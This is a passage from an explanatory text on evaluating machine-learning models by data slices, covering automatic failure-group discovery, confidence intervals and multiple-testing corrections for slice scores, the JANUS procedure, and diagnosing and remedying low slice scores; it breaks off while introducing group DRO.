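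### Language models

Slice Finder and Domino were designed for models whose answers are clearly right or wrong, but a language model can continue a text in many acceptable ways. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) therefore compare two models, looking for kinds of words to which one model gives a higher probability than the other when those words actually come next.

They used about 80 million words from web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. They represented each word by 768 numbers that describe it in its context, plus the two models' probabilities for it. They gave the probabilities extra weight so that the other 768 numbers would not dominate. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, to learn 3,000 features. The words that activate a feature most form a candidate slice.

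Tjuatja and Neubig kept a feature if the median difference between the two models' probabilities was above 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the groups and checked the names. When it failed, the researchers corrected the name or dropped the group.

The comparisons used models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families, which are now several generations old. Average perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), hid many differences between the models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama had a perplexity of 9.9 and its chat version 13.9, yet the chat version was better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, including narrative styles and particular grammatical constructions. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed in perplexity by less than 0.1, but this comparison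 found more distinguishing features than any other.

Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether the features held when the models wrote freely. They picked eight strings that one model should use more often, based on the features, and counted them in 500 texts from each of the two 13-billion-parameter models. Six differed in the expected direction by more than chance would easily explain, though three of those only narrowly. BehaviorBox is a good way to learn how two models differ, but many of its features concern tabs, spaces and quotation marks, and a company can't predict which model will misread a complaint from a higher probability for a tab.

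Success is easier to define when a language model fixes software, because the fix either passes its tests or doesn't. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) searches for groups of such tasks to retest a system after an update. Muse and colleagues argue that one new failure proves little, since a better model can still fail tasks that the old one solved, and that the overall score doesn't show which behavior got worse. Their program groups tasks by how the system worked on them, for example how often it switched between exploring the code, editing it and testing it. The system's results were more consistent within these groups than within groups from two standard clustering methods. But developers only know which group a task belongs to after the system has attempted it, so they can't use the groups to predict whether it will fail a new task.

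### Asking a person about a few examples

A single mistake can suggest a pattern. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answered Montreal when asked whether London or Montreal is further north. The model may associate cold places with the north. A program could search for similar questions, and a person could label which of the resulting errors belong to the same pattern. Active learning means choosing the examples whose labels would improve the program most.

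They tested this on a collection of online comments that people had already labeled for toxicity and many other properties. The program represented each comment by the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and had to learn which comments belonged to a given slice. It reached high accuracy after a few hundred labels for comments that mention women or Christians. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad" or "disagree", were harder, probably because they have no typical vocabulary. For "disagree", the best version was right about membership 85.8% of the time after using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Requesting labels for the comments the program was least certain about worked better than requesting them for random comments.

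The 85.8% accuracy is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues don't report how common the slice is. If 80% of the comments were outside it, a program that always answered "no" would score 80%. They also picked the highest accuracy on the test data for each version, which tends to inflate the result. People had defined all the slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that a program can learn to recognize a slice with little effort, but not that it can find a new one. That is still useful to an evaluator who suspects that sarcasm is a problem and doesn't want to label 2,000 reviews by hand.

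### Groups built from concepts

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which has no information about how the failing model reached its answers. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) consider such descriptions unreliable, so they use a concept bottleneck model in *CB-SLICE*. This kind of image model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone.

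CB-SLICE takes the images the model got wrong and changes their predicted concepts one at a time to see which ones affect the label most. It then clusters those images by the model's confidence in the influential concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move an image out of it.

Konforti and colleagues used four datasets with known failing groups, such as birds on an unusual background, blond men, cats outdoors and a rare pair of handwritten digits. For each known group, they took the discovered group that matched it best and measured what share of the discovered group's members belonged to the known group, first among the ten most typical members and then among all of them. The table gives the averages for one of the two ways they trained the concept model.

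| Dataset | Top ten, Domino | Top ten, CB-SLICE | All members, Domino | All members, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
| Faces | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| Pairs of digits | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

CB-SLICE had two advantages that make this comparison less impressive. It clusters only misclassified images, so correctly classified ones can't dilute its groups. Its concepts also included the attributes that define many of the known groups, such as the birds' backgrounds and the color of the digits, so for those groups it only had to find which combination of named attributes was failing. In this respect CB-SLICE is closer to Slice Finder than to Domino.

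CB-SLICE's explanations are more persuasive. In one group, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds. A water background alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. CB-SLICE showed that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", a concept that applies almost only to waterbirds in this dataset. The method requires someone to train a concept model and supply good concept labels. If the company uses a different model in practice, the explanation may not hold for that one.

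### Do discovered slices help people?

Finding a group helps little if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs in which an image model often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some came from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's mistakes. The students described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly.

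The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description and ran the model on them. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
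|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over random mistakes was statistically clear. The study involved 15 students and one image model, so the evidence is modest, but it is better than most because the model's failures were natural and the researchers checked the students' conclusions.

A common objection to discovered groups is that they are incoherent. *FailureAtlas* attributes this to the embeddings, which mix many attributes together. The matching photographs suggest that groups from Domino and PlaneSpot are more coherent than random mistakes, though far from perfect. However, coherence was a poor guide to whether a description was correct. Students' descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of groups from the two programs.

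Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs pick out the examples in a category on which a model does worst. A program might show the company 20 kettle reviews that model A got wrong, even though A gets most kettle reviews right. The group would look coherent, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that A fails on kettle reviews in general.

A description can also fit its group badly. The three students who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and all three disagreed for 30%. Automatic descriptions have similar problems. Konforti and colleagues found that Domino's keywords for a group of misclassified women's faces included "man". They propose tying the description to the model's own concepts. A simpler remedy, which works for any method, is to treat the description as the definition of a new slice, collect examples that fit it and score the model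 on them. If the model also does badly on these examples, the description is useful even if it doesn't explain why the model fails.

### Planted and natural failures

Most evaluations of these methods use failures that the researchers planted, so that the correct answer is known. Real failures may be harder to find. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced SpotCheck, a system for planting failures in artificial images, and found that methods do better when a model has one planted failure than when it has several. Tests with a single planted failure may therefore overstate how well a method works.

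Planting weaknesses can also make a method look worse than it is, because a trained model usually has other weaknesses and the method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues reduced this problem by also testing on simulated predictions whose other errors were random, though these are less realistic than a trained model's predictions.

The best reply to the objection is to test methods on natural failures. The trends found with SpotCheck also held for models trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. *GH-ESD* (2025) goes further with a benchmark in which experts labeled groups of real mistakes by several object detectors and a model that outlines objects. Such benchmarks contain only the failures the experts noticed, so they too can miss a method's most original finds. For now, success on planted failures is a reason to try a method, but the success rate isn't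 a reliable estimate of the share of real failures it will find.

### When to search

No search is reliable enough to replace direct tests of slices where failure would be dangerous. Named slices are also better for comparing versions of a model, because a search can return different groups each time.

Searching is most useful when a model is new, when the test set is large or when users report mistakes that no named slice explains. If the data have well-recorded attributes, Slice Finder or a similar program is the natural choice because it returns rules that anyone can apply. Grouping by embeddings makes more sense for images and free text without such attributes.

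Reading the mistakes may be enough when the test set is small. Model A made only 180 mistakes, which one person could read in an afternoon. Students who saw 20 random mistakes at a time were still right in about a third of cases. With 200,000 reviews and 18,000 mistakes, a program that groups similar mistakes would save a lot of reading.

A discovered group is only a suggestion until someone confirms it on fresh data, and *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) makes that confirmation a condition for using any of these methods. If the weakness is real and matters, the evaluator can write a rule that defines the group, set a minimum score for it and add it to the list of named slices.

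## Telling real gaps from chance

A model that is right on 90% of all reviews with negation will often score a few points more or less on any particular 100 of them. A low slice score can therefore mean that the model is weak on that subpopulation, or that the slice happens to contain unusually many hard examples. Scores on small slices vary most, and anyone who scores many slices will find some low scores even if the model has no weak spot.

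### The margin of error of a slice score

If a model has accuracy $a$ on a slice of $n$ examples, the standard error of that score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

The usual margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, which gives an interval that should contain the true accuracy in 95% of cases. At 80% accuracy, the margin is about 11 points for 50 examples, 8 for 100 and 4 for 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

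On the company's 400 reviews with negation, model A scored 75%, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and model B scored 85%, with a margin of 3.5. Because both models answered the same reviews, the company can measure B's lead more precisely by comparing their answers review by review. Suppose B alone was right on 60 reviews and A alone was right on 20. B's lead is then 10 points with a margin of 4.3, compared with 5.5 if the two scores came from separate sets of reviews. Either way, the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

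A's lead of 0.4 points in average accuracy is much less certain. Even if the two models disagreed as rarely as their slice scores allow, that lead would have a margin of error of 0.9 points, so the 2,000 reviews don't show which model is more accurate on average.

The simple formula makes the margin too narrow for small slices. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that simple intervals came close to 95% coverage only when a subgroup had about 100 cases or more. If a model answers all 20 questions in a slice correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and therefore a margin of zero.

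Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

For 20 right answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The choice of formula can change the conclusion. In Goel and colleagues' report on BERT, the model got 31 of 39 examples with negation in the premise right. The simple interval (67% to 92%) includes the model's overall accuracy of 90.9%, but the Wilson interval (64% to 89%) does not. When the conclusion depends on the formula, the slice is too small to show whether the gap is real.

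Both formulas assume that the examples are independent. If the 400 reviews came from 100 customers who wrote four each, and the model's errors on one customer's reviews had a correlation of 0.3, A's margin would grow from 4.2 points to nearly 6. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, accounts for such correlation by resampling whole clusters of related examples instead of single ones. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for clusters gave unreliable intervals when there was little data.

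### How many examples a test needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a gap that really exists. To detect a difference between accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ with 80% power, in a test at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)\big]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

examples. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this comes to 196, or roughly 200 in each group. A fall to 70% needs only about 60, but a fall to 85% needs about 680. The slice can be somewhat smaller if the comparison group is large. With 1,600 other reviews, about 130 in the slice are enough to detect the fall from 90% to 80%.

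Many real slices are smaller than this. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* compared two types of clinical model and found that only 57 of 156 subgroups had adequate statistical power. The largest estimated gap was in a subgroup where the estimate had substantial uncertainty.

An evaluator who can collect more examples doesn't have to fix the number in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending a language-model evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. Collecting examples until a gap looks significant, by contrast, makes false alarms more likely.

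### False alarms among many slices

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on 5% of slices that have no real gap, so an evaluator who tests 172 such slices should expect about 8.6 false alarms. In the Salesforce study, Goel and colleagues examined 172 slices and reported 12 as weak. They don't name a statistical test, even in their appendix, and they don't give the slice sizes or mention a correction for the number of slices.

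If they used an ordinary 5% test, chance alone would produce 12 or more false alarms about 15% of the time, assuming independent slices. Overlap between slices would make such a high count more likely. Even the largest drop, 18%, could be due to chance on a small slice. On a slice of ten texts, it would amount to about two extra mistakes. Some of the 12 weaknesses may well be real, but the published results don't show which.

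Observed worst-group accuracy usually underestimates the true value, especially with many small groups, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 20 subpopulations and the evaluator has 100 examples of each. The expected lowest score is about 84%. If the evaluator divides the same 2,000 examples into 100 slices of 20, the expected lowest score falls to about 70%, even though the model is still 90% accurate on every slice.

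Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects other common summaries, including the difference between the highest and lowest scores and the largest gap from the average. The size of the error is easiest to calculate for the variance between groups. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of the score on group $k$, and there are $K$ groups, then on average

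$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2 .$$

In the example with 20 slices, every standard error is 3 points, so the scores will typically have a standard deviation of about 3 points even though the true accuracies are identical. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the last term.

Confidence intervals for the variance need a further correction. A common way to calculate them is to bootstrap, which means resampling the data many times and recalculating the variance each time. But the original scores already contain chance errors, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy and bootstrapped 95% intervals for the variance between them. None of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value of zero, even when they subtracted the term above. When they also subtracted the extra error from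 resampling, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

They also tried this on a model that predicts high incomes from census data. Without the corrections, the share of high earners that the model identified seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups, but with the corrections, the data were consistent with no difference.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest way to guard against mistaking chance for a real gap is to write down the subpopulations before looking at the results. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for this kind of analysis, compares choosing them afterwards to p-hacking, or trying analyses until one looks significant.

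Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing every pair of the 32 combinations of five yes/no attributes would take 496 tests, while comparing each combination with its complement takes only 32. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) defines the complement as all other examples. *meval* uses a complement that differs on every attribute, so it compares long reviews that contain negation only to short reviews that don't. This gives a sharper contrast but leaves out many reviews.

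The evaluator then calculates a p-value for each slice, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%, but for 172 slices it requires a p-value below 0.0003, so the test will detect only very large gaps or gaps in very large slices.

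Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict. Its aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged slices that are false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag subgroups as follows:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th p-value with $\frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$, or another chosen rate in place of 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value that is no greater than its threshold, and flag that slice and every slice before it.

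Suppose the company listed 20 slices in advance, including the four that Slice Finder scored for model A. The other 16 have p-values above 0.05.

| Rank | Slice | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negation | below 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Long and kitchen | below 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | Kitchen | 0.006 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | Long | 0.013 | 0.0100 |

With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the company flags the first three. Without a correction it would also flag long reviews, and with Bonferroni it would flag only the first two.

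These slices overlap, so their tests aren't independent. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that in large samples Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate for overlapping groups if the outcome has only two values, such as right and wrong. Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter version, controls it under any kind of dependence. For 20 tests it divides each threshold by about 3.6, so the company would no longer flag the kitchen slice.

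All of these corrections must count every slice that the evaluator looked at, including those that never reach the final report.

### Testing on separate data

An automatic search may examine thousands of slices, and correcting for all of them would leave few findings. The alternative is to search one half of the data, then use the other half to test only the slices found. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier performs unusually well or badly, splits the data this way and then corrects for multiple tests on the second half.

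A gap usually shrinks on the second half because the search favors slices whose gaps were exaggerated by chance on the first. *Measurement Under Selection* reports an example from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts. The error rate on examples with many names and similar phrases was 36 points lower than on the others in the half used for searching, but only 5 points lower in the other half.

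Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each half, so the test has less power. The second half can also serve as a test only once, because if the evaluator changes the slices after seeing its results, that half becomes part of the search.

*SubROC* uses a randomization test to get p-values on the second half, which avoids relying on a formula for the standard error. The program draws 1,000 random subsets with the same size and mix of labels as the slice and counts how many have a score at least as extreme as the slice's. Suppose model A makes five errors on a slice of 20 reviews and 180 errors on all 2,000. A random set of 20 would contain 1.8 errors on average, and about 3% of random sets would contain five or more. That is fairly strong evidence of a real gap if the company named the slice in advance, but very weak evidence if it picked the slice as the worst of 50.

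### JANUS

Repantis, Gawde and Singh combine several of these ideas in JANUS, the procedure that they introduce in *Measurement Under Selection*. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator lists yes/no properties of the examples, such as "long question", before looking at the errors. The examples are split into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. On the discovery set, the program calculates a gap for each property, which is the error rate with the property minus the error rate without it.
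3. It creates decoys by repeatedly picking a property at random and shuffling its yes/no labels across the examples. A decoy has the same group sizes as the original property, but its gap is due to chance.
4. It uses the decoys to choose how large a gap must be to count, in either direction.
5. It reports a property only if the gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points, and if both groups are large enough.

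For step 4, let $L$ be the number of properties and $K$ the number of decoys. At a threshold $\tau$, $R(\tau)$ properties and $D(\tau)$ decoys have gaps at least that large. The estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))} .$$

For example, if eight of 200 decoys (4%) exceed the threshold, we would expect 0.4 properties out of ten to exceed it by chance. If six properties exceed it, the estimated share of those six that do so by chance is 0.4/6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%.

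The researchers first tried it on 160 questions that they wrote for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. Each question asked for a renewal code in a document full of linked tables. Half of the questions took one lookup, from project to code, and half took three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model's error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the one-lookup questions. Several of the wrong answers were keys from an intermediate step in the chain.

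JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of the six involved long chains, so they are closer to one finding than to five. The sixth was a lower error rate when the rows needed for the answer came late in their tables. This shows that JANUS can recover a very large effect that the researchers built in, which is a fairly easy test.

They also tried two public benchmarks, LongBench v2 and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. JANUS confirmed no groups on either, while SliceLine returned groups from LongBench v2 with error rates of up to 93%, compared with 51% overall.

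Benjamini–Hochberg, with a false discovery rate of 10% and the same holdout check, confirmed the same six properties and again found nothing on the benchmarks. To compare how often the two methods report a gap when none exists, the researchers shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any association with a property was accidental. In a separate simulation, they gave one property a real gap and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

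| | Lookup questions | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Properties confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| False reports, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| False reports, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Power for a 5-point gap, JANUS | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Power for a 10-point gap, JANUS | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Power for a 15-point gap, JANUS | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

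JANUS gave more false reports than Benjamini–Hochberg in all three settings, partly because it used few decoys. With only 100, there might be none with a gap that chance could easily produce. In a second simulation, using 1,000 decoys on LongBench v2 cut false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%, still more than with Benjamini–Hochberg. The researchers don't claim JANUS is better, and their results give no reason to choose it over Benjamini–Hochberg with a holdout set.

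Power is low mostly because the samples are small. With 80 questions in the discovery set and half of them in the slice, the observed gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so a real gap of 10 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Power reached 80% only when the real gap was about 36 points for the lookup questions and MuSiQue, and about 46 for LongBench v2. More data would not help detect a real gap of 5 points, because the holdout check requires an observed gap of at least 10.

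### Borrowing strength from other slices

When no more examples are available, an evaluator can improve the estimate for a small slice by using the model's results on other slices. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, do this with a method called empirical Bayes. They first predict a slice's accuracy from features such as its topic and the model's confidence. Then they take a weighted average of the prediction $f$ and the observed accuracy $Z$:

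$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + A}\, f + \frac{A}{\sigma^2 + A}\, Z .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error of the observed accuracy, and $A$ is the variance of the true accuracies around their predictions. Suppose the prediction is 90% and true accuracies typically differ from it by 5 points. If a model gets 70% of a slice right, the combined estimate is 86% for a slice of 20 examples and 73% for a slice of 400. The estimate for the small slice is closer to the prediction because its observed accuracy is more uncertain.

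Fogliato and colleagues tested this method on four small language models by drawing samples from large benchmarks and comparing the estimates with the accuracy on all the data. On multiple-choice questions, its squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the observed accuracy alone, and its confidence intervals were 20% narrower. It did slightly worse than the observed accuracy on one set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most subgroups were large.

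*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's performance on each subgroup using the attributes that define it. Its test set of 5,000 diabetes patients included only six Hispanic women aged 80 or over. The regression estimates the model's performance on these women partly from its results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other patients of that age. It also includes a term for each exact combination of attributes, so with enough data it can still detect a problem specific to that combination.

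These methods assume that slices resemble each other in some way, which makes them risky for critical subpopulations. If only 20 of the X-rays had shown a pneumothorax without a chest drain, using results from the other cases to estimate performance on this slice would probably have overstated it. A combined estimate is useful for deciding where to collect more data, but a high estimate is not enough to conclude that the model is safe on a small critical slice.

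### When a test finds no gap

A test that finds no gap may have had too few examples to detect one. JANUS confirmed no gaps on MuSiQue, but it would have missed a real gap of 15 points more than 90% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence against gaps of that size. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in how often their diabetes model missed patients who later returned to hospital. They conclude that the samples were too small, not that the model worked equally well for everyone.

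To show that a model does well enough on a slice, the evaluator has to assume it doesn't unless the whole confidence interval lies above the minimum score. Model B's 85% on 400 reviews with negation has a Wilson interval from 81% to 88%, so the company can be fairly confident that B meets a minimum of 80%. If the company had only 100 such reviews and B got 85 right, the interval would run from 77% to 91%. B might still meet the minimum, but the company would need more reviews to find out.

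## Finding the cause of a low slice score and acting on it

If a low slice score is unlikely to be due to chance, the evaluator needs to find out why the model does badly on that slice, because the remedy depends on the cause. Retraining won't help much if the labels in the test slice are wrong, and relabeling won't fix a shortage of such examples in the training data.

### Six causes and how to check for them

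| Cause | Check | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harder or ambiguous inputs | Several people label a sample independently, to see how often they agree | Better inputs, or a person decides |
| Wrong labels | Someone relabels a sample without seeing the old labels or the model's answers | Relabel and score again |
| Different class proportions | Compare accuracy separately for each true label | Work on the class the model handles badly |
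| Too little training data | Retrain with half of the slice's training examples, to see whether the score drops | Collect more examples |
| Spurious correlation | Compare examples where the correlation holds with examples where it doesn't | Balance the training data |
| Another attribute that often comes with the slice | Compare examples that share that attribute | Work on that attribute instead |

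Several of these can be true at once, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others.

Wrong labels can make a good model look weak. Suppose a model is right on 95% of a slice but 10% of the labels are wrong. If there are two possible labels and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labeling mistakes, the model's answers will match the recorded labels only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Jain and colleagues cite evidence that label errors can have a disproportionate effect on measured gaps between groups. The sample for relabeling should include examples that the model apparently got right, because correcting only its apparent errors can raise the score but never lower it.

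Class proportions affect a slice's accuracy whenever a model handles one class better than another. A model that correctly classifies 95% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones will score 92% on a slice where 20% of reviews are negative, and 86% on a slice where 60% are negative.

The company could split its 400 reviews with negation by their true label to distinguish a spurious correlation from a shortage of training data. Suppose 300 of the reviews are negative. If model A gets 270 of these right but only 30 of the 100 positive ones, such as "can't fault it", it is probably treating negation as a sign of a complaint. If A gets about 75% of each group right, a shortage of training data is more likely.

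### Length or negation?

A slice can score badly because its members often have some other attribute that the model handles badly. In a new version of the example, 400 of the 2,000 reviews are long. Negation appears in 60% of the long reviews and 10% of the short ones, which again makes 400 reviews with negation. Model A is right on 83% of the long reviews and 93% of the short ones, so it seems to have trouble with length.

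| | With negation | Without negation | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 180 of 240 (75%) | 152 of 160 (95%) | 332 of 400 (83%) |
| Short | 120 of 160 (75%) | 1,368 of 1,440 (95%) | 1,488 of 1,600 (93%) |

Length has no effect once we hold negation fixed. A scores 75% on reviews with negation and 95% on the others, whatever their length. The whole ten-point gap exists because long reviews contain negation more often.

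Summarizing long reviews before giving them to A would not help if the summaries kept the negation. Raising A's accuracy on negation to 85% would bring its accuracy on long reviews up to 89% without any work on length.

This comparison needs enough reviews in all four combinations of length and negation. If every long review contained negation and no short one did, the test set couldn't separate the effects of the two. The company could then add a neutral sentence or two to short reviews and see whether A's answers changed. The real cause might also be something that often occurs with negation, such as sarcasm, so the same check is worth repeating with other attributes.

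### When equal scores are the wrong target

Some performance gaps between slices would remain even if a model were as good as possible, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* argues for groups of people.

For example, suppose a model gives every patient's exact probability of developing a disease. In one group, half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 95% risk, so the model can predict the outcome correctly for 95% of them. In another group, everyone has a 40% risk, so the best prediction is "no disease" for everyone, which is correct for 60% of them. Without new information about the second group, developers could make the two accuracies equal only by making the model less accurate for the first.

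More data of the same kind would not close this gap. Even the best possible predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the situations the paper analyzes.

The argument that some cases are just harder is sound, but it is easy to misuse because nobody knows the best possible score on a real slice. A developer who makes it should have evidence, such as disagreement between experts. Even a gap that nobody can close may be a reason not to use the model. If a critical subpopulation requires a score of at least 80% and the best achievable score is 60%, the model is unsuitable for it.

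### Causal assumptions and weighted estimates

The paper recommends starting with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Evaluators draw the graph from what they know about the field, and it helps them distinguish four simple ways groups can differ.

| Pattern | How the groups differ | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs differs, but the same input leads to the same outcomes | The inputs |
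| Outcome shift | The mix of inputs is the same, but the same input leads to different outcomes | Neither inputs nor outcomes alone |
| Label shift | One outcome is more common, but each outcome looks the same | The outcomes |
| Presentation shift | Outcomes are equally common but look different | Neither inputs nor outcomes alone |

The last column assumes that the model doesn't use group membership as an input. With outcome or presentation shift, using it generally improves the predictions.

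Evaluators can then test an explanation by reweighting the data. Let $A=a$ mean that an example belongs to group $a$, let $V$ be the attribute that might explain the gap, and let $m$ be the score on each example. The weighted estimate compares the group's score with the whole population's score after giving the population the group's mix of $V$:

$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A=a] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,m]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = P(A=a \mid V).$$

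For the long reviews, $V$ is negation. Each review with negation gets a weight of 0.6, because 60% of such reviews are long, and each of the others gets 0.1. Model A's weighted accuracy on all reviews is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 300 + 0.1 \times 1{,}520}{0.6 \times 400 + 0.1 \times 1{,}600} = 0.83 .$$

That equals its accuracy on long reviews, so $T_a$ is zero and negation explains the gap. Suppose instead that A was right on 65% of the long reviews with negation and 90% of the short ones. Its accuracy on all reviews with negation would still be 75%, but accuracy on long reviews would fall to 77%. $T_a$ would be −6 points, so length would matter as well.

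The researchers tried this on data from a large US survey, dividing people by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between groups for a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, but generally not for a model that predicted who had public health insurance. Using race and ethnicity as an input to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly every group. An explanation that works for one task may therefore fail for another, even with the same survey and groups.

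A model can have a weighted difference of zero and still be poor. Model A has no unexplained gap on long reviews, yet it gets a quarter of all reviews with negation wrong. The paper acknowledges that under covariate shift, even a very poor model passes the test if it doesn't use group membership. The result is also uninformative if the groups barely overlap, because group membership can then be inferred from the inputs, and controlling for the inputs will explain almost any gap.

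### Selection bias

All of this assumes that the test data represent the people or inputs the model will be used on. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 with a disease. The records contain everyone from the first group, but only the patients with the disease and half of the healthy ones from the second, perhaps because doctors in one region test only people with symptoms. The disease rate in the records is 10% for the first group and 18% for the second.

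A model that fits these records perfectly will overestimate the risk in the second group. A test on the same records won't reveal the error, because the model's predictions match them. Reweighting by attributes in the records won't reveal it either, unless we assume something about who is missing.

Causal assumptions help evaluators decide when this is a danger. If an example's inclusion depends only on its inputs or only on its group, a model that makes the best use of both will still be right about the full population. This is not guaranteed when inclusion depends on the outcome together with the inputs or group, as it does here. The evaluator therefore has to find out how examples got into the test set, which may mean asking the people who collected them.

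### Choosing what to do

Blocking the release makes sense if a critical slice scores below its minimum and there is no reliable way to keep such inputs away from the model.

If there is, the company can restrict the model's use instead. It could send reviews with negation to its staff and use model A for the rest. If staff are right 97% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 91% to 95.4%, but they would have to read a fifth of all reviews. This works for negation because a simple rule can find most of it before the model runs, but no such rule exists for sarcasm. Restriction also defeats the purpose if the excluded cases are the ones where the model is most needed, as with the patients who had a pneumothorax but no chest drain.

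New data should target the cause of the low score. If the company collects 1,000 more long reviews, only about 600 will contain negation. If it searches for reviews with negation instead, all 1,000 will be relevant. If the test labels turn out to be wrong, the company should check the training labels too, since the same instructions probably led to the same mistakes in both.

A better starting model may also help. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on image tasks rose consistently when they started from networks trained on larger image datasets.

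### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_f \max_g \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big] ,$$

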